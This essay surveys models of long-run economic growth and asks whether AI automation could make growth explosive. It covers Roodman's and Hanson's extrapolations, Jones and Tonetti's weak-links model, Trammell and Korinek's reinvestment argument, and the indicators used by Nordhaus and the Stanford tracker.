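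Because B is close to 1, each doubling should take about half the time left before the formula reaches infinity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that population should therefore have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It now grows by about 1 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 70 years, and the forecast's error margin is too small to explain the difference. The formula did predict population correctly for some thirty years after its publication, until the 1990s. Von Foerster probably would not have been surprised that it then failed. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that the original paper discussed social and biological limits that would keep numbers in check.

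Roodman applied a more careful version to world output. In his model, the growth rate equals sY^B plus a constant for depreciation. Random shocks continually push output up or down, so a plague or a lucky invention can alter its later path. Using data since 10,000 BCE, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent.

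In half of the model's simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047. Errors in the ancient data hardly affect this date. When Roodman divided the earliest figures by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, the date moved to 2050, and when he multiplied them instead, it moved to 2043.

Recent data matter far more. With a series that stopped in 2000, the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2031. Adding 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. If we ignore shocks and depreciation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. For that time to be 28 years in 2019, output would have had to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. It had grown by only about 3.7 per cent a year since 2000, and at that rate the same equation gives a date around 2069.

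Roodman reports this weakness himself. When he fitted the model only to the data available before each date, it predicted too little output for the first century of the Industrial Revolution and too much for the years since 1960. The model also performs badly on income per person. When it is fitted to either world or French incomes, income in its typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. When Roodman fitted the model to the full million years, it implied a 98 per cent chance that growth would never take off.

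He doesn't expect infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than 200 years of growth suggest, and that it could either speed up greatly or collapse. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and output begins to explode but then falls to zero.

### A few jumps or one long curve?

The long record may show a few separate jumps in the growth rate rather than continuous acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided history into periods, each with its own constant growth rate, and let each period blend into the next. His preferred model has three periods.

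| Growth mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error of this model was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best simple curve of von Foerster's type, which reached infinity in 2004. Some of this advantage comes from having more parameters to adjust. The data for the hunting period are also very weak. Hanson took one of his two early population figures, half a million, from a 1984 article. Roodman later found an apparent arithmetic error in that article, whose assumptions imply a figure of nearly 10 million.

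Hanson then estimated that if another jump resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double about every two weeks, and the change could come within a century. He based this on three past jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting populations. Three cases are a weak basis for extrapolation, particularly when one of them does not involve an economy.

The model has also predicted growth poorly since Hanson wrote. It places the present in the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry, and implies growth of about 5.7 per cent a year around 2020. Actual growth was about two percentage points lower. Hanson's model and Roodman's curve both overestimated growth because they implied that it should still have been rising.

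*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) is the most thorough criticism of the view that growth has accelerated over thousands of years. Garfinkel rejects the claim that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output. He collects radiocarbon research suggesting that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. He also argues that the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution, and that Kremer's regressions show only that population growth has increased. He thinks that growth before the modern era was probably irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

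Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that proportional growth, where B equals 1, is the wrong hypothesis to test. Any B above zero leads to infinite output, and his own estimate is 0.55. He also objected that Garfinkel had not specified how large or how persistent the errors around each model should be, so nobody can say which model fits better. But he accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. His model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10 per cent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was.

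Garfinkel's argument is stronger for the period before 1500. The rates in Roodman's table show no clear upward trend between 1000 BCE and 1500, though the margins of error are wide enough to hide one. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the long acceleration in his writing about the future, concedes in *A note on historical economic growth* that the fit is ambiguous. But Garfinkel's criticism does not make another acceleration unlikely. If growth has jumped at least twice for reasons that economists only partly understand, they cannot rule out a third.

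### Why the acceleration stopped

In Kremer's model, more output meant more food, more surviving children and eventually more people to have ideas. Davidson argues that this stopped being true in the richest countries from about 1880, as people there had fewer children when they became better off. Extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer led to more people, so labour ceased to be an accumulable input. The remaining accumulable inputs, capital and technology, had exponents too small to keep growth accelerating.

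The timing supports this account. Income per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900, soon after their birth rates began to fall. World output kept accelerating for longer and fell behind Roodman's model only after 1960. Birth rates also fell later in most of the world. The worldwide average dropped from about 5 children per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

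Fewer births explain why growth stopped accelerating better than they explain why it then stayed so steady. Davidson thinks it stayed steady because the number of researchers grew exponentially while new ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. He is about 75 per cent confident that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of income. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that models of this kind fit both the earlier acceleration and the later steady growth, because they predict that growth accelerates when higher output raises population and not otherwise.

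Roodman is less convinced. American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth of income per person hardly changed. Davidson's account fits these figures if a rising share of people became researchers, but that share cannot rise for ever, so he expects growth to slow this century unless something else changes.

There are several rival explanations:

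- **A single change of technology.** Most papers on very long-run growth describe one transition around the Industrial Revolution. In one version, technology improves until firms can profitably switch to methods that need much less land. Growth then settles at a higher rate, and there is no long acceleration whose end needs explaining.
- **Institutions.** Economists such as Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu treat laws and political arrangements as more fundamental than population. If they are right, a larger workforce would not by itself have sped up growth.
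- **Too many firms.** In a model by Pietro Peretto, research has increasing returns, but new firms keep entering and spread it more thinly, which holds growth steady. Davidson objects that the number of firms would have to grow faster than population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) favours the population account over the institutional one because it explains several things at once. It predicts acceleration when food limits population, slower growth when population growth slows, and a maximum long-run growth rate close to the maximum rate of population growth, about 3 per cent a year. Evidence from the five isolated regions also supports it. The surprising speed of the Industrial Revolution supports a single transition, and Davidson concludes that both population feedback and a single transition probably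 played a part. The two are compatible, because feedback between people and ideas could have brought the world to the point where a new kind of technology became profitable.

### People, capital and ideas together

None of these accounts attributes the acceleration mainly to the return on capital. Kremer's derivation doesn't include capital. The economy "reinvests" its output by feeding more children, and growth accelerates because everyone can use each new idea without using it up. For example, every farmer can copy the design of a plough, even though the plough itself can work in only one field at a time.

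Roodman includes capital in his illustrative economy, where capital, population and skills each have an exponent of 0.3 and land has the remaining 0.1. Doubling capital, population and skills together would raise output by 87 per cent, which is less than double, so these three inputs could not accelerate growth without better technology. Once technology also responds to output, the combined exponents exceed one and growth can accelerate.

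The long record is therefore evidence that growth can accelerate when people, capital and ideas all increase with output. It does not show that owners could have produced the same acceleration by saving more and reinvesting their returns. The period since 1880 is a closer test of this, because capital and technology continued to accumulate after rising output no longer increased population. Growth in the leading economies did not speed up during that period.

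### Which period to extrapolate

Forecasts depend heavily on which part of the record they extend.

| Record | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| American output per person since 1870 | Constant growth rate | About 2% a year to 2100 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Roodman's equation | Infinite output, median date 2047 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE–2000 | Roodman's equation | Infinite output, median date 2031 |
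| World population, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Roodman's equation | Infinite population, median date 2175 |
| World output, 2 million BCE–2000 | Hanson's growth modes | Doubling about every two weeks, possibly within a century |

If world output grows by 2.5 per cent a year, it will be about seven times as large in 2100 as in 2019. Roodman's model instead gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30 per cent.

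Even experts' growth forecasts may depend on the period they have in mind. A survey that Davidson cites showed experts growth rates for 1900–2000 and nothing earlier. On average, they forecast that income per person would grow by 2.1 per cent a year to 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90 per cent likely that growth would average less than 5 per cent.

Davidson would give more weight to the last 150 years for near-term forecasts, because those data are better and more recent, and more weight to the long record for distant ones. This is sensible if we don't know why growth changed. But if Davidson's own explanation is right, the mechanism behind the 10,000-year curve has stopped, and the period since 1880 is the better guide for now. The older record would become relevant again if output could once more be turned into additional workers and researchers, which Davidson thinks sufficiently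 advanced AI would make possible.

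## Growth when machines can do all the work

Suppose people could once more turn output into workers, this time by building machines that can do any job. Trammell and Korinek describe the simplest economy of this kind with the equation

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, A is what one unit of capital produces in a year, and B is what one worker produces. Machines and workers do the same work, so the millionth machine adds as much output as the first. As machines multiply, the workers' contribution, BL, becomes too small to matter. Growth then approaches sA − δ, the rate in the AK economy, where s is the saving share and δ is yearly wear.

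Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth in such an economy unless people save almost nothing or A is very low. In the Solow economy described earlier, an extra unit of capital added about 11 per cent of its value to yearly output. If machines that replaced workers added no more than that, A would be about 0.11. Saving 24 per cent of output would then add 2.7 per cent to the capital stock each year while 5 per cent wore out, so capital could not sustain growth by itself.

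| Yearly output per unit of capital (A) | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Long-run growth if people save 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 9 years | None from capital alone |
| 0.21 | 4.8 years | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 7% |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 19% |
| 1.46 | 8 months | 30% |

Full automation therefore removes diminishing returns, but explosive growth also requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce. The more people save, the more expensive the machines can be. If people saved half of output, growth would reach 30 per cent even with machines that took 17 months to produce output worth their cost.

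Labour's share of income falls towards zero even if nobody's wage is cut. Suppose workers produce 67 a year and 300 units of capital produce 150 (A = 0.5). Labour's share starts at 31 per cent. With a saving rate of 24 per cent, it falls to about 3 per cent after 30 years, although workers still earn 67 in total.

If A also rises, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Trammell and Korinek expect A to rise because inventors gain more from improving machines once machines are plentiful. Starting from 0.5, A would reach the explosive level after about 54 years if it rose by 2 per cent a year, and after 11 years if it rose by 10 per cent.

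The effect on wages is less certain. Wages stagnate if machines are perfect substitutes for people and only the machines improve. If people remain even slightly different from machines, abundant capital makes their work more valuable and wages rise quickly, unless some other input is scarce.

### Would people stop saving?

Owners could consume the proceeds instead of saving them. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets people reach a given level of wealth while saving less. Automation also shifts income between groups. Today, people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live on wages, so the shift might raise saving. But it might lower saving if retired people own most of the machines and are spending down their wealth.

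Hanson's equation for savers, r = p + ag, shows why such changes do not usually stop growth. Rearranged, it is g = (r − p)/a, where p is impatience and a measures how reluctant people are to let their consumption rise steeply over time. If A is 0.5 and wear is 5 per cent, the return is 45 per cent. Even with a high a of 4 and impatience of 3 per cent, consumption grows by 10.5 per cent a year, which requires people to save 31 per cent of output. As A rises, the saving share falls towards a lower limit of 1/a, or 25 per cent.

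Trammell and Korinek prove more generally that if A keeps rising at a constant rate, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth unless a rises without limit as people get richer. People would have to become so satisfied that they would not postpone consumption even for enormous returns. Even if most people felt that way, the few who didn't would keep saving and eventually own nearly all the machines.

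A government could still stop the process through taxation. A 90 per cent tax would cut a 45 per cent return to 4.5 per cent, and if the government spent the revenue on consumption, growth would fall to 1.5 per cent a year, even with *a* equal to 1.

### Land and other scarce inputs

Machines still need space, materials and energy. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input, which they call land for short. If land earns 5 per cent of income, production is

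Y = Z M^0.95 N^0.05

where M is machines together with the workers they can replace, N is land, and Z is total factor productivity, which raises the output of everything.

In the long run the stock of machines grows as fast as output, so g = g_Z + 0.95g, where g is the growth of output and g_Z is the growth of productivity. This gives g = g_Z/0.05, so output grows 20 times as fast as productivity. In an economy where capital earns a third of income and labour is fixed, the same calculation gives only 1.5 times. The difference comes from reinvestment. A 1 per cent improvement in productivity raises output by 1 per cent, and with a constant saving rate the stock of machines eventually grows in proportion. The extra machines add another 0.95 per cent to output, which leads to more machines, and so on until the total gain is 20 per cent. With an exponent of a third, the successive gains are 1,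 0.33, 0.11 per cent and so on, and the total is only 1.5 per cent.

American productivity has grown by about 1.2 per cent a year since 1950. If that continues, the automated economy would eventually grow by 24 per cent a year and the ordinary one by 1.8 per cent. Even 24 per cent is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, and the rate is constant because land keeps growth exponential rather than accelerating.

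The result is very sensitive to land's share of income. Long-run growth would be 12 per cent if the share were 10 per cent, but 6 per cent if it were 20 per cent. Trammell and Korinek put the share for natural resources below 5 per cent and see no clear rise, but the share is much higher if it includes urban land.

Reaching these rates could also take a very long time. Suppose machines already do all the work, capital starts at three times yearly output, people save 24 per cent of income, and land earns 5 per cent of income. Growth begins at about 4 per cent a year, reaches 9 per cent after 50 years, and is still below 14 per cent after a century. If the first machines can instead produce their own cost in a year, growth is about 19 per cent from the start. The multiple of 20 is therefore a poor guide to growth in the first decades after automation, which depends mainly on how productive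 the first machines are.

The equation also holds land's share of income fixed however scarce land becomes relative to machines. If land and machines are gross complements, land's share rises towards 100 per cent and output eventually grows only as fast as people learn to use land and energy more efficiently. If land's share starts at 5 per cent and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited machines could raise output 20-fold before the scarcity of land stopped growth. With an elasticity of 0.3, they could raise it less than fourfold.

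Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and the rare-earth metals used in electronics are spread thinly through much of the crust. Estimates suggest that other inputs replace energy poorly over short periods but considerably better over longer ones. Rapid growth could therefore continue for a long time, but not indefinitely. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would rise 5,000-fold in about 32 years.

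### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

All these models assume from the start that machines can do all the work. Jones and Tonetti ask how an economy reaches that point when machines take over one task at a time. In their model, the tasks that improve slowly limit output, and they call these tasks "weak links".

To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 tasks that have long been essential in a sector and that people could in principle do. They asked it how much of each task machines did at different dates, and averaged the answers. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

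They use this rate to separate the effects of better machines and better workers. Labour's measured productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, the concentration of workers on fewer tasks alone adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year. People getting better at their tasks and all other sources of labour productivity growth therefore add about −0.1 per cent a year. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so nearly all of that growth must have come from better machines. Since capital earned 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

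This figure is lower than in the January 2026 draft, where Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found a gap of 6.2 points. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's answers than on the elasticity. If the true automation rate was half as high as those answers imply, the gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and machines would hardly have improved faster than people. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times, but this will not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time. Their estimate also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which is plausible but untested.

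### Why slow tasks limit output

Jones and Tonetti show the force of weak links by supposing that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share q of costs and σ is the elasticity between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − q))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite software would raise output by about 2 per cent, and with an elasticity of 0.3, by less than 1 per cent. If AI did all cognitive work, estimated at a third of costs, infinitely well, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5. At 0.75 it would more than triple. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones's published article, in which replacing half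 of all inputs raises output by 19 per cent, the result the formula gives with an elasticity of 0.2.

These are one-off gains, calculated with the other tasks held fixed. In the full model, some output also goes to research, which improves machines. Firms then automate more tasks, and output rises again. Jones and Tonetti follow this loop along three paths.

| Path | Tasks left to people | Capital share | Eventual growth |
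|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None after some date | Rises to 100% | Accelerates until income is infinite |
| Baseline | Shrink towards zero but never vanish | Stays near 36% | 19% a year |
| Incomplete automation | 3% for ever | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year |

On the incomplete path, machines become so abundant that they earn almost nothing, and output grows only as fast as people improve at the last few tasks. The three paths eventually differ greatly, but they are almost identical for the next 75 years. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person is about 3 per cent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 per cent above it in 2060. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075.

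In January, Jones and Tonetti had found gains of 4 and 19 per cent for the same years. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show 4 and 15 per cent for those years. The estimated gains have therefore stayed small through several changes to the model, but the predicted long-run outcome has changed. In January the baseline path led to infinite income. In March it settled at 19 per cent growth, because the lower elasticity had reduced the strength of the feedback from 1.40 to 0.95, and only a value above 1 produces an explosion when population is constant. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 per cent. Nobody can measure the feedback precisely enough to tell which of these outcomes to expect.

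Even at the January feedback value of 1.40, income would take about 178 years to become infinite if growth started at 1.4 per cent a year.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a break with the past, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March version, growth is above 6 per cent by 2030 and close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The small gains by 2060 thus depend on assuming that AI automates tasks at the historical pace, and are not evidence that it will.

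Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once people no longer do the slow tasks, so the important question is when general-purpose robots arrive. Bayesian Investor expects them around 2030 and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario.

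This is a fair reading of the model, since growth explodes on Jones and Tonetti's own full-automation path. The date is much less certain. Bayesian Investor expects AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to carry over to physical ones, and regards the remaining obstacles in robotics as mostly ordinary hardware engineering. But such engineering can still take decades when a product has to work safely in millions of different homes and building sites.

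### Data and capital accumulating together

AI systems need data as well as machines, and much of the data comes from doing the work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model this loop in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, performing a task produces data that makes machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones, and firms then use machines for more tasks. For instance, a self-driving taxi records journeys that help to train the next version.

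Farboodi and colleagues solve the model both with and without capital accumulation. When the capital stock is fixed, automation can be fast at first but is always slow in the end, because the share of tasks left to people declines as a power of time. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, by contrast, the share halves about every 41 years.

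When people can also reinvest output in capital, the same economy reaches infinite output at a finite date. Farboodi and colleagues prove that this happens even if tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. Wages stagnate in the long run because workers help produce the data used to train the machines that replace them.

This theorem is the clearest theoretical case that reinvestment matters, since the explosion appears only when capital can accumulate. But it assumes that data never lose their value and that machines eventually learn every task. Under the theorem, the explosion could also be 20 or 500 years away, so it does not contradict Jones and Tonetti's projection of small gains by 2060.

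### Objections to growth driven by capital

**Demand for human services.** People may keep paying human carers, athletes, musicians and priests even if machines could do the work. Trammell and Korinek take this possibility seriously. They note that total spending on horses and sailing boats has not approached zero, although engines do most of the work that horses and sails once did.

Demand for human services could preserve jobs without preventing rapid growth. If people always spend 30 per cent of their income on human services whose quantity is fixed, and machine-made goods grow by 40 per cent a year, total consumption grows by 28 per cent a year. Growth slows to the pace of human services only if people spend an ever larger share of their income on them. Even then, machines that build machines could multiply rapidly while consumption grew more slowly. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy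 in which capital replaces labour only in making capital goods. If capital in that economy grows by 30 per cent a year and has an exponent of a third in the production function for consumer goods, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year.

**Regulation.** A law that reserves a task for people can make it a permanent weak link. If such laws covered 5 per cent of tasks and machines became infinitely good at everything else, output would rise less than fourfold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Conversable Economist lists political and organisational change among the factors that could hold growth back.

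The usual reply to the argument that regulation would prevent explosive growth is that countries compete. A country with 2 per cent of world output that grew by 30 per cent a year would overtake the rest of the world combined in about 17 years if the others grew by 3 per cent. But the others could refuse to sell it chips or minerals, and countries might agree on common rules. Regulation is therefore a serious reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin as soon as the technology allowed it, but a weaker reason to think it would never happen.

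**Construction delays.** Factories, mines and power stations take years to build. If investment would make capital grow by 40 per cent a year when new machines start work at once, a one-year delay reduces growth to about 30 per cent, and a three-year delay reduces it to 21 per cent. Delay also reduces how much growth speeds up when machines improve. With a three-year delay, doubling the machines' productivity raises growth from 21 to 31 per cent, compared with 40 to 80 per cent without any delay. Delays of this length could keep growth below the explosive threshold for a long time, though automated builders might shorten them.

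**Obsolescence.** Albrecht warned Trammell and Patel that easy substitution does not guarantee growth. The warning also applies here, as the first row of the table of machine costs shows.

His point that faster progress makes machines obsolete sooner is weaker after full automation. An owner loses money when a better model appears, but output falls only if she stops using the old one. A machine that needs an operator may not be worth running once wages have risen, whereas one that runs without an operator is worth running as long as its output is worth more than the cost of its energy and space. Obsolescence would slow growth mainly where energy or space was scarce. For example, a data centre with a fixed power supply may gain by replacing working chips with more efficient ones.

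**Control of the machines.** Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised Trammell and Patel for assuming that people would keep control of the machines and property rights would survive even when machines could do everything better than people. This is a strong objection to forecasts about which people will be rich. It matters less for total output, which can grow whoever owns the machines, unless owners stop investing because they expect to lose their property, or whoever takes control has no interest in producing more.

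### What steady growth implies about full automation

The growth record is good evidence that labour was a bottleneck. Because every economy so far has had that bottleneck, the record does not show how an economy would behave without it.

Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make robots worth buying, and the model behind their argument illustrates the difficulty. If capital's exponent is a third, firms start to build robots when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot. Suppose a robot costs $2 million, and capital per worker starts at $250,000 and grows by 2 per cent a year. Firms build no robots for about 70 years, and during that time economists see only steady growth and a stable labour share. Then firms start building robots, and growth begins to accelerate.

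She would have seen the same data if nobody could ever build the robot, so we cannot infer from steady growth whether labour will remain a bottleneck. People who expect explosive growth still have to show that machines can do the remaining work, that they can do it cheaply enough to reproduce quickly, and that land, energy and delays would allow such growth.

The history of automation is more informative about the speed of the transition. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines went from doing a third of tasks to doing about four fifths, yet there was no lasting rise in American growth. Conversable Economist notes that computing power became about 100 million times cheaper over half a century, and growth stayed near 2 per cent. Automating half of the remaining tasks might therefore change growth very little. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only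 once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

He also considers a gloomier reading, in which electricity, engines and computers only kept growth from falling below 2 per cent. AI might then be the next invention needed to keep growth at that rate.

If machines took over the remaining tasks at the historical rate of 1.7 per cent a year, the share left to people would fall from 19 per cent to 1 per cent in about 173 years. At 5 per cent a year it would take 59 years, and at 30 per cent about 10.

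The historical rate of automation is a sensible starting point, but it comes mostly from machines that did one job each. A combine harvester could not learn other tasks, so automating each of those required another invention. A system that can learn many tasks might take over many at once, and the rate would then rise well above any recorded since 1950.

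## Signs of change in recent economic data

If machines were about to take over most of the remaining tasks, some economic statistics should change before growth reaches 30 per cent a year. The Yale economist William Nordhaus listed these statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he had circulated in draft since 2015.

### Nordhaus's tests

The cost of computing fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. Nordhaus argues that such a fall speeds up total growth only if information can easily replace other inputs. His model economy has two inputs, labour and information capital, and only the capital improves. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below one, better computers eventually have no effect on growth.

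Nordhaus's January 2017 draft simulates an economy in which the number of workers is fixed, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth passes 20 per cent a year, the rate Nordhaus treats as the singularity, at about the time capital's share passes 80 per cent. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The draft also compares six predictions with American data.

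| Prediction | American data | Result | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Earlier studies and recent data: close to one | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1890–2014: peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | 1948–2015: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years |
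| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Since 1960: slow fall | Negative | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Since 1960: rising, mostly through intellectual property | Positive | Over 100 years |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside the computer industry | To 2014: no broad acceleration | Negative | – |

The two dates are straight-line extrapolations. If capital's share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the years used to measure the trend.

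A slow rise in capital's share is weaker evidence against a singularity than it looks, because the share also rises slowly at first in Nordhaus's simulation. Under the CES formula with an elasticity of 1.25, a 10 per cent yearly rise in effective capital per worker lifts a 40 per cent share by just under half a percentage point a year, which is about the rate he measured. The productivity figures are stronger evidence against one. If capital's share is 40 per cent and capital improves by 10 per cent a year, this alone adds about 4 percentage points to output growth, but total factor productivity grew by only 1.0 per cent. Something other than fast-improving machines probably raised the share, and Nordhaus suspects that housing and measurement errors explain part of the rise.

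Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that are quickly becoming cheaper, which would raise total growth. Across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, spending shifted slightly away from such goods. This slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Hanson discussed the 2015 draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias. By his count, the data had the opposite sign from four of the six predictions, and the other two implied that a singularity was at least a century away. He thought the paper set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

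Jones and Tonetti's later model matches steady American growth with an elasticity well below one, but still produces an explosion if machines eventually do every task. Such an economy would fail most of Nordhaus's tests for decades before the explosion. The tests are therefore good evidence against his own mechanism but much weaker evidence against others. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, similarly objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and depend on strong assumptions about how technology would change.

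### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies a revised list of 12 indicators to newer data and updates the results monthly. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data, usually from 1997 to 2019, and allows deviations from the trend to last for a while, as booms and slumps do. It then simulates many alternative histories, refits the trend to each one to allow for estimation error, and projects values for the years after 2019. These projections stay flat at the trend's 2010 level. The lab compares the average of the latest year of data with the simulated one-year averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th to the 95th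 as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence, and anything else as neutral.

The lab converts shares to logits, ln(x/(1 − x)), before fitting the trend, so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55 per cent.

These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Rating | The lab's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
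| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of equipment | Mild | Back to its level in the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising again since the pandemic |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
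| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |

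The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", but six of the 12 indicators fell on the positive side and none on the contradictory side. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 would be expected on each side by chance.

But because the lab measures change from 2010, a share that was already rising before then can earn a strong rating by continuing to rise at the same speed. The lab deliberately counts this persistence as evidence, and it accounts for both strong ratings, so neither shows that anything changed when AI arrived. Three of the other positive indicators are also hard to interpret as a break from trend, since two describe what kinds of capital firms own and the third, electricity, has risen only slightly.

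### Capital's share along a supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the indicator closest to the argument from reinvestment. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across the product's whole supply chain.

Suppose a chip sells for $100. The chip factory pays $20 in wages, keeps $40 for its owners and spends $40 on materials. The materials firm pays $10 of that in wages, keeps $10 for its owners and pays $20 to a mine. The mine pays $15 in wages and keeps $5 for its owners. The chip factory's owners receive $40 of the $60 in income it generates, or two thirds. Along the whole chain, owners receive 40 + 10 + 5 = $55 and workers receive $45, so the network-adjusted capital share is 55 per cent.

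Real supply chains loop back on themselves, because mines use chips too. One can handle this by writing an equation for every product:

v = k + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where v is the product's network-adjusted share, k is the part of its price that goes directly to the producer's own capital, and each a is the part spent on an input with its own share. Solving all the equations together gives every product's share. In the example, v is 0.25 for the mine, 0.375 for materials and 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.55 for chips.

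When the share is 100 per cent, nobody in the chain is paid for labour, and the lab treats this as a complete loop in which capital reproduces itself. Growth responds little until the share is close to 100 per cent. If a product is also the main machine used to make it, a 1 per cent gain in productivity eventually raises its output by 1/(1 − v) per cent, where v is the share, by the same reasoning that applied to land. Output rises by 2.2 per cent when v is 55 per cent, 2.9 per cent when v is 65 per cent and 20 per cent when v is 95 per cent.

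A high capital share alone does not prove that such a loop exists. Housing has a high share because most rent goes to owners, but houses are built by people and do not build other houses. Higher profit margins also raise the share, even if no workers are replaced. The share in electronics is therefore worth watching alongside the highest share in any sector, because computers help make other computers. The flat share in electronics is fairly informative because both automation and higher margins would have raised it. It is less informative about factories abroad, which matter because the United States imports most of its computers.

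### Capital relative to output

Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise ever faster, but the lab drops this test because the ratio could rise or fall. Firms may at first build a lot of capital that cannot yet replace many workers, which raises the ratio. Later, if growth comes mainly from capital, each unit of capital has to produce more, which lowers the ratio.

The ratio of capital to output might fall a long way, so a rising ratio would be the wrong sign to look for. In the automated economy described earlier, capital would be worth only about eight months of output once growth reached 30 per cent a year, compared with three years of output in the ordinary Solow economy.

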